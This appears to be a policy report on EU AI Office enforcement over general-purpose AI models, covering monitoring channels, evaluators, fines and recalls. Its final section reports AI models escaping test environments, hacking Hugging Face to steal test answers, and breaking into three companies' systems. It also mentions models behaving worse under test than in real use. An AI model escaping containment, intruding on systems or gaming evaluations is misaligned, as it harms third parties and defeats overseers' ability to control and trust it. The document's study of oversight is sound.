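The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert, currently 31 of 60. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it decides to do none of these, it closes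 the alert.

Unlike a complaint or a newspaper article, an alert requires the Office to consider a risk by a fixed date. But the panel has no permanent access to the models. Its members have to rely on public information and their own research, or persuade a third of the panel to support a request for information, which the Office can refuse.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models until its own powers began a year later. The plan can hardly have worked, because the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The panel first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). No alert appears to have become public by early December.

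### Live data from the provider

All these channels deliver information after something has changed or gone wrong. Article 14(4) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 covers a faster one, in which a provider shares information with the European Commission in real time or nearly so, for instance through an API. The Commission sets the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to suggest alternatives. The provision does not itself oblige providers to share information this way. To demand it, the Commission would probably have to use its power to request information or to evaluate the model, and justify why it needs a continuous supply.

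Every hour, a provider could report the hash of the weights in use, each filter's version and threshold, and the number of requests checked and blocked. None of this would reveal what users write. If the number of blocked requests dropped to zero, the AI Office could ask about it the same day. Smaller failures would be harder to spot, because nearly all flags are false alarms.

The Office could also run its own daily test of 100 harmful requests that a filter is known to block 95% of the time. On most days the filter would block between 91 and 99 of them. If it blocked only 80, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The requests would have to vary so that the provider could not add them to a block list, and the Office would need to stop the provider from closing the Office's test accounts.

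The Commission has not publicly reported using Article 14(4) for any model.

### Open-weight models

Once a provider has published a model's weights, others can easily prove which model it released. Anyone can hash the downloaded file, and anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy and compare it with a commercial service, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama. But a match identifies only the copy tested. Other people run altered versions on their own machines, where the provider can't monitor logs or close accounts.

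The Code covers open-weight models in scattered clauses rather than a separate chapter. Providers of these models can meet the duty to give external evaluators access by making the weights available for download. Searching software repositories and public forums is much more important for these models, since it may be the only way to learn that someone is circulating a version without refusal training. The provider must still report serious incidents, but will often hear of them from the police or the press.

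Responsibility is also harder to assign. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing safeguards takes far less. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training. Someone who removes a model's refusals will therefore almost never take on a provider's duties, and a company that only hosts the altered version usually won't either.

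If the AI Office finds a dangerous flaw, the original provider can correct the next release and take the old file off its website, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The most useful check on these models is therefore before publication. Examiners should test the weights without any filters and after fine-tuning, because some people will use them that way. Staged access also helps, because the provider can watch how people misuse the model on its own service before deciding whether to publish the weights.

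## Who carries out the checks

In addition to its legal powers, the Commission needs people who know how to use the methods in the last four sections. It can draw on its own staff, contractors, a scientific panel and independent experts. It can also read the results of testers the providers engage.

### The AI Office's own staff

Henna Virkkunen gave the official staff figure in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament before the new powers began. The AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

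The best estimate is that about 40 people do the technical work, though press reports differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in late July. On 31 July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people, but the New York Times still put it at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet arrived, or the 38 may be the existing unit.

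Forty people working 44 weeks a year supply 1,760 person-weeks. If they spend a third of that time examining models, and one evaluation takes six people eight weeks, the unit can complete roughly twelve evaluations a year. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, so each would get about one evaluation a year, though some release a new model every few months.

The checks also require staff with different skills. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity, which is useful for checking how a provider protects its model's weights. Judging whether a model's reply would help someone grow a pathogen requires a biologist, and interpreting a model's activations requires another kind of specialist.

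The Office has had trouble hiring. More than 100 days after it was set up, it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The adviser's post matters because many questions in this work have no official answer, such as how many trials without a failure are enough.

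The British AI Security Institute started faster than the AI Office. Within three months it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article also found that at least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. Both sums are early funding, not current spending, and the two bodies do different work. The institute does research, while the Office has to write guidelines, answer complaints and prepare legal decisions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

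Two other EU bodies have their own testers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. They don't need a provider's permission to test a model that anyone can download, so testing these models is a good way for officials to gain experience before a contested case.

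### Contractors

The AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it announced a €9,080,000 tender for technical assistance, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four of the lots match the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use the technology. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the contractors on these five lots, including workshops with the Office to model how each harm could occur.

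FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include GovAI, SaferAI and SecureBio (2026), which had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on the sociotechnical lot, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

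The average lot is worth about €1.5 million. If a consortium of six shared it equally, each member would get about €250,000, enough to pay for only a few specialists for a year. But the contracts can give the Office tests that no provider has written or seen. To keep that advantage, the Office has to stop contractors from reusing the same tests in work for a provider.

### The scientific panel

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the 60-member scientific panel, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to Uuk. Members are selected based on expertise and nationality, with one to three from each EU country if suitable candidates apply. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term.

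The panel's members advise the AI Office and send it qualified alerts. They can also examine models themselves if the Commission appoints them as independent experts. They cannot replace a permanent technical staff, because membership is not a full-time job.

### Independent experts and external evaluators

The Act and the Code use similar names for two groups of outsiders with different employers and powers. Independent experts work for the Commission under Article 92, while providers engage external evaluators to meet their commitments under the Code.

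| | Independent expert | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The Commission | The provider |
| Basis for access | A Commission decision, with fines for refusal | An agreement with the provider |
| Who sets the questions | The Commission | The provider and the evaluator |
| Who gets the results | The Commission | Usually the provider first, and the AI Office through the Model Report |
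| Rules on independence | Article 68 of the Act and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | The Code, and criteria the AI Office is developing |

The same organisation could test a model for its provider at one time and for the Commission at another, so the two roles are easy to confuse. For example, a provider might announce that "independent experts" found its biology filter effective. If the provider engaged them, it probably also agreed with them on which version to test and for how long. Their result may be sound, but it is part of the provider's evidence, and the Commission can still check it with its own experts.

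### How the Commission chooses its experts

Article 3 of the implementing regulation lists what the European Commission must consider when it assesses an expert's independence:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission

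The expert must also make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

The rule on contracts also covers work for providers other than the one being examined. If an organisation tested a Google model in March and the Commission wants it to examine an OpenAI model in November, the Commission must take the Google contract into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the organisation. The rule also protects OpenAI, which would not want a competitor's contractor to study its weights.

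Some financial ties also last longer than 12 months. Uuk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list on the stock market. Suppose a researcher left one of them two years ago and still holds shares worth €2 million. If a damaging finding lowered the share price by 5%, the researcher would lose €100,000. The contract rule might not cover this case, so the researcher has to disclose the shares in the declaration of interest.

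Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call for applications, keep a standing list of suitable candidates, and later appoint people from that list without another selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures, which would suit a company or a consortium.

Appointing a panel member directly is likely to be the fastest option in an emergency. But if the panel itself issued the alert, a member who voted for it has already taken a view on the model. The Commission could avoid this problem by appointing someone who did not vote for the alert.

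A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also end one if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if their circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence. (The clause on objections refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 3, though its meaning is clear.) The high standard of proof makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. But it also means that a provider with a reasonable suspicion it cannot prove must rely on the Commission's goodwill.

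### Scoring the providers' evaluators

The AI Office is also developing criteria for the external evaluators that providers engage. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations, and published a report in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to score evaluators on qualification and independence. They should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be able to evaluate a model's systemic risks. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

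Participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops. The European Commission had said in its invitation that the workshop would not cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for its own independent experts.

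Which evaluators the Office chooses will depend partly on how it combines the two scores. Suppose it gives each evaluator up to ten points for skill and ten for independence. If it adds them up, an evaluator with nine for skill and three for independence ties with one that has six for each, so great skill would make up for heavy dependence on the provider. A minimum score in each category would prevent this, but would leave fewer evaluators to choose from.

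There may already be too few qualified outside assessors. The think tank interface recommended that the Code require outside assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for a qualified assessor failed. The final Code similarly exempts a signatory from using external evaluators if it looked early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. The signatory must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the Office sets demanding criteria for assessors while the field is small, more providers could use this exemption.

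### Skills learned at the companies

Much of the relevant experience comes from the companies the Office supervises. The British institute became capable quickly partly because it hired people who had worked at those companies. Organisations that have never worked for a provider may lack experience with unreleased models and internal monitors. The Office selected participants for its July workshop partly for their record of high-quality evaluations. This criterion is sensible, but it favours organisations with good access to models.

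The scarcity of qualified evaluators also limits whom the Commission can appoint. Suppose only 20 organisations can carry out a demanding evaluation, and 14 of them have had a contract with some provider in the past year. If the Commission excludes all 14, six remain to cover every kind of risk, and some of those may lack the secure facilities to handle model weights.

Unpaid evaluators can also depend on the companies whose models they test. An organisation that publishes studies of unreleased models needs companies to give it access. If it writes a harsh report, the company can choose someone else next time without giving a reason. The Code's rule against retaliation covers evaluators who test a released model responsibly, but it would be difficult to prove that a company passed over an organisation because of an earlier report.

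It makes more sense to exclude people with current contracts with providers or shares in them, publish the remaining ties, and put people with different backgrounds on the same team than to exclude everyone who has worked at a lab. A blanket exclusion would lose too much expertise and would not solve the problem of conflicts of interest. A former employee can tell the team where a company is likely to keep its monitoring logs, and a colleague without that history can decide what the logs show. Public contracts also help, because an organisation with steady government work depends less on a provider's goodwill. This arrangement requires accreditation by someone other than the companies, as interface also recommended.

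### Evaluators inside the companies

Several organisations want outside evaluators to work inside the companies for extended periods. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop on such "embedded evaluations" in January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, qualified outsiders would get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents to assess systemic risks. The Office cites proposals by Apollo Research, GovAI and the AI Evaluator Forum.

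The Commission can already request employee-level access, but only for a stated purpose and a limited time. An evaluator embedded at the provider could notice things that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a provider might run a safety test four times with different settings and put only the best result in its Model Report. An evaluator who had worked beside the testing team for months would probably know about the other three runs.

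The call asks whether evaluators should see a company's training data, incident records and internal-only models, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen an assessment, and how to judge the expertise of people whose best work is confidential.

How much outsiders learn would depend on publication rights. A provider needs the right to remove details that would help an attacker, but it could use the same right to hide an embarrassing result. The Office therefore asks whether reports should indicate what the provider removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions. It also raises the possibility of publishing a list of the access requests that the provider refused. This would be especially useful because a report that finds no problems means little if the evaluator never saw the incident records.

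The main danger is capture, in which inspectors gradually adopt the outlook or serve the interests of the company they inspect. Inspectors who share an office with a safety team for a year will come to like some of its members and may hope to join the team. They may also advise on a safeguard and later have to assess their own idea.

The call mentions two precautions, rotation and cooling-off periods, and both have drawbacks. If a new evaluator needs three months to understand a company's systems, one who is replaced after six months would spend half their time learning, while one who is replaced after two years would spend an eighth. A cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator may not work for the company, removes the hope of an immediate job offer, but it also makes the work less attractive to people who are already hard to recruit.

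Hungary has proposed giving such a team public authority. Its informal discussion paper of October 2026 proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model they consider dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, noted on 1 December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar suggestions, including a role for independent outside experts. But Tanács argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough and that governments need to take up these ideas.

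A public team would not depend on providers for its contract and would be harder for them to ignore. But Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step as long as providers largely define for themselves what counts as safe. A team with the power to stop a model would need an agreed standard for when to use that power. Otherwise, each decision would depend on which experts were involved.

The power to stop a model would also make the team partly responsible for the models it lets through. If its experts watched a model's development for six months without objecting, the provider could use that in its defence when the Commission later tried to fine it. Experts who work inside a company should therefore not also decide whether it has broken the law, and their presence should not count as approval.

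## From a finding to corrective measures and fines

Suppose the Commission's experts send 2,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot, and its biology filter misses 30 of them. That 1.5% failure rate exceeds the 0.5% limit in the provider's own Framework, but the result doesn't yet oblige the provider to do anything. The Commission has to use Article 93 of the AI Act to get the filter fixed or Article 101 to fine the provider, and its decision has to hold up in court.

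### Measures under Article 93

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint
- reduce a risk, if a Commission evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
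- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

These requests are orders in all but name, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it can demand a better filter. An alarming Model Report or a whistleblower's message could justify starting the evaluation but not replace it.

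The article sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, even though that step is much harsher. But the Commission would find it hard to defend a recall as necessary if it had never tested whether a better filter would be enough.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

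In the example, the provider might promise to retrain the filter within 30 days and keep its failure rate below 0.5% on tests the Commission chooses. Specific wording matters because nobody could prove that a provider had broken a promise to "strengthen its safeguards". A specific promise would probably fix the filter long before a contested case could, but it would not settle what Article 55 requires, so other providers would learn little from it.

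If the provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to prove the underlying infringement, or request the same measure under Article 93 and fine the provider for refusing.

### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it incorrectly, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

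| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |

Article 101 has no special rule for small firms, unlike Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, extended this relief to slightly larger firms, known as small mid-caps, but left Article 101 unchanged. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000 for breaking the main rules on high-risk systems, but up to €15 million if it develops a general-purpose model. Its only protection against the larger fine is the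 requirement that every fine be proportionate.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads "turnover" as the whole group's turnover, which matters for an AI developer inside a large corporation. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

Within these limits, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

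### Emergency measures

An ordinary case takes time. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months of the duties taking effect for large platforms in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

In urgent cases, Article 5 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the European Commission take interim measures before proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

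The Commission's power to order interim measures may be vulnerable in court. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such measures, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly provides for them. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, which can fill in the details of a law but not add essential elements to it. A provider could argue that a power to block a product before a full investigation is essential. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the infringement that prompted the measure.

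### From the opening of a case to a decision

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens proceedings for a fine. By early December 2026 it had not publicly opened any, although Uuk reported in November that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The draft of March 2026 offered only 14 days (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, but annexes that only provide evidence don't count towards this limit. A provider that disputes the filter test can therefore summarise its objections in the reply and attach its own test results. Three weeks is short for repeating a large test, so the provider would probably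 ask for an extension.

Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can also request access to the file. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' confidential information redacted. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the other documents and the unredacted versions, and they may not tell the provider what they have read. They must inform the Commission if they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. Even these experts cannot see the Commission's internal documents, unless the Commission needs to disclose them to prove the infringement.

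These rules protect companies whose secrets are in the file, but they make a technical dispute harder. The engineers who built the filter are most likely to spot a mistake in the Commission's test, but they may see only a redacted version. The provider then needs outside experts, who are scarce. If the Commission later wants to appoint one of these experts to its own evaluation, it must first consider the expert's recent contract with the provider.

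If the Commission relies on a set of test requests, it may have to show them to the provider, which could then train its filter on them. The Commission should keep a second, undisclosed set for checking whether the provider has fixed the problem.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing infringement this period starts only when the infringement ends. For example, if a route for business customers bypasses the filter from September 2026 to March 2028, the Commission has until March 2033. Further steps, such as an invitation to a structured dialogue, can extend this deadline to March 2038 at the latest, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

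### The draft rules for AI systems

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft of a second regulation, for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a developer's own chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft covers access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. The draft keeps the ten-year limit and access through outside advisers, and lists six steps that restart the five-year limitation period. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

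The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft. It asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on time limits.

The larger differences come from the Act itself. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, order a company to preserve data, and fine it for breaking a binding commitment. The Office must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that coercive measures on a member state's territory still require coordination with national authorities.

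The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that keeps ignoring an order about an AI system. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments for models in its rules for setting the amount, but gives the Commission no express power to impose them.

### What the Commission has to prove

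The evidence the Commission needs depends on what it wants to do:

| Step | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement |
| Request to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that gives rise to serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Reasons why the step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine for inadequate mitigation | Proof that the provider broke Article 55 intentionally or negligently |

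A fine is the most difficult step because Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks without setting the level required. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses similarly loose wording in the part of the Code on who in a company is responsible for risk. The paper considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, along with two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect.

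Applied to Article 55, *effet utile* favours the Commission. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests reduces the risk, but anyone can get past it by trying a few times, so accepting it as "mitigation" would make the duty to mitigate risk almost meaningless. Proportionality favours the provider, because the Commission can't reasonably demand a filter that never fails if such a filter would also block thousands of biology students.

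The Commission will therefore need a more concrete standard than the word "mitigate". The provider's own Framework is the most useful one, since a company that set itself a limit of 0.5% can hardly call it unreasonable. The Commission could also use the methods of comparable companies as a standard.

The Commission also has to prove at least negligence. A provider that ignored an evaluator's warning about the filter was probably negligent, but it may not have been if the testers broke the filter with a technique nobody had known about. Internal emails and dated test results may matter more for proving negligence than the failure rate.

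### Test results in court

No EU court appears to have ruled on the duties of model providers yet. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first two Court of Justice cases to invoke the AI Act concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI.

In competition law, which is probably the best guide, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The courts leave the Commission some room in complex economic assessments, but since the 2005 *Tetra Laval* judgment they have also checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine against the chipmaker Intel, largely because of errors in the Commission's economic analysis. The Court of Justice upheld that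 judgment in 2024. The courts could likewise annul a fine that rests on a flawed safety test.

In the filter example, 30 failures in 2,000 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 2.1%. Even the lower end is twice the provider's limit of 0.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. With 14 failures, the observed rate would be 0.7%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 1.2%. The true rate could then be below the limit, and the Commission would struggle to prove a breach. The provider couldn't use the same result to show that its filter meets the limit either. The result might justify a request to improve the filter, but probably not a fine.

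The provider will also question whether the test resembled real use. It can argue that the examiners had inside information, or that the model misunderstood the situation. OpenAI's researchers found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the provider's lawyers would cite that result. The Commission should therefore record every request, reply and setting so an outside expert can repeat the test.

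The Commission also needs the version of the model that it tested. It has no express power to make a model provider preserve an old version, although it has that power for data on AI systems. It could ask for a cryptographic commitment when it gets access, but that would only identify the right file, and the provider could still delete it.

Interpretability results would be easier to challenge if the Commission relied on them alone. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" activates whenever a model answers questions about its own safeguards. The provider's experts could reply that such labels are often wrong, that the feature may not affect the answer, and that another autoencoder might not find it. Published research supports all three objections. The Commission would do better to use the feature as a lead, find conversations in which the model deceives someone, and base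 its case on those.

Some white-box evidence is much stronger. For example, recalculated probe scores can show that the service let through requests it should have blocked. Anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the calculation without having to interpret what the activations mean.

The Commission can also use the provider's own documents as evidence against it, since a company can hardly dispute its own figures. But documents that suggest the provider complied are weak evidence that it did. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that adding paperwork to a process the provider controls does not necessarily provide independent verification.

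### What the Code is worth as a defence

The Code of Practice creates no presumption of compliance, so a signatory whose filter fails badly can still be found non-compliant, even if it has written every document the Code requires. The recitals to the July 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect".

The Code should still help a provider. The Commission will find it harder to prove negligence if the provider followed its Framework, had outsiders test the filter and repaired the flaws they found. If the Commission imposes a fine anyway, Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

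The Code can also count against a signatory that does not follow its own plan. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an offence. But if a signatory's Framework requires a second filter at a certain level of capability and the signatory releases the model without one, the Framework is good evidence that it knew what was needed. A provider that hasn't signed avoids this problem but has more to explain from the start.

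### Recalling a hosted model and recalling published weights

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further distribution, while recall also covers products customers already have, for instance by disabling them. For models, the difference between the two depends on where the weights are.

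If a model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can withdraw and recall it in the same step by refusing requests from the EU. Cornelißen points to the US blocks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. Most customers would lose access at once, though some users would get around the block by connecting through another country. The provider would also have to cut off any cloud companies that resell the model.

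This also means that a recall would harm people who have done nothing wrong. The firm in Lyon would lose its hiring tool overnight unless it could switch to another model. In many cases a restriction could be enough. For example, the Commission could limit the model to approved customers until the provider repairs the filter.

A recall can hardly work once a model's weights are published, because the provider cannot control the copies people have already downloaded. Article 93 applies to providers, so a request to the original developer does not bind people who have reposted the file on other websites. A fine can still punish the developer and discourage careless releases, but it does not make the published model any safer.

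The Commission has to act before these models are published, and interim measures are the obvious tool because they can keep a model off the market. But the Commission needs evidence of an infringement by then, and the Code allows a signatory to send its Model Report as late as the day of release, when the first downloads may already have begun. The AI Office should therefore ask for test results as soon as a provider notifies the Office of a model it plans to publish.

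## The first cases and the dispute over internal testing

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during their developers' internal tests. These are the first incidents the Commission has publicly taken up with individual companies under its new powers, and in early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act covers a company's internal tests.

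### The summer incidents

OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reports that they did it to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public. A Commission official said on 31 July that the two developers would send more information, and that the Commission would see whether it had to follow up "more formally". The Commission's powers to compel answers began on 2 August.

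### From briefings to formal questions

The documents the companies volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the Office had sent each company a request for information about the incidents.

The Commission said less in public. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but named no company, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Five days earlier she had told the scientific panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Her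 description also fits the general requests from August. The Commission had not named the recipients of those requests, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), so the speeches alone don't confirm a separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

A Commission spokesperson gave clearer information in November, when the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk summarises the subjects:

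- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The question about effects in the EU matters to the legal dispute. Euronews had reported that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, and an anonymous Commission official had cited this to argue that the Act applies. A month later, the Commission was still asking where the effects were. It may have been checking what it had heard, or it may not yet have had evidence of them.

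On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

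A case would also carry political risk. The Next Web notes that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### The argument that the Act exempts tests

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during a test. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, it was already an open question in April 2025 whether the Act applies to the development phase at all.

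Two exemptions could support Scannell's view. Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic much. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model must have no other purpose to qualify.

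Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to separate scientific research from product research. Under that law, the distinction depends on the scale and purpose of the work, and scientific experiments are expected to take place under controlled conditions. A model with a planted flaw, built only so that researchers can practise finding it, would qualify as scientific, but a commercial model that its developer tests before selling it would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science is done on a huge scale (at CERN's particle collider, for instance) and research often ends up in products later, but a model that has broken into another company's systems is not under controlled conditions.

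Article 2(8) is much more useful to the companies because it applies whatever the research is for. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 confirms that this includes product research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models still in development, supports the same reading.

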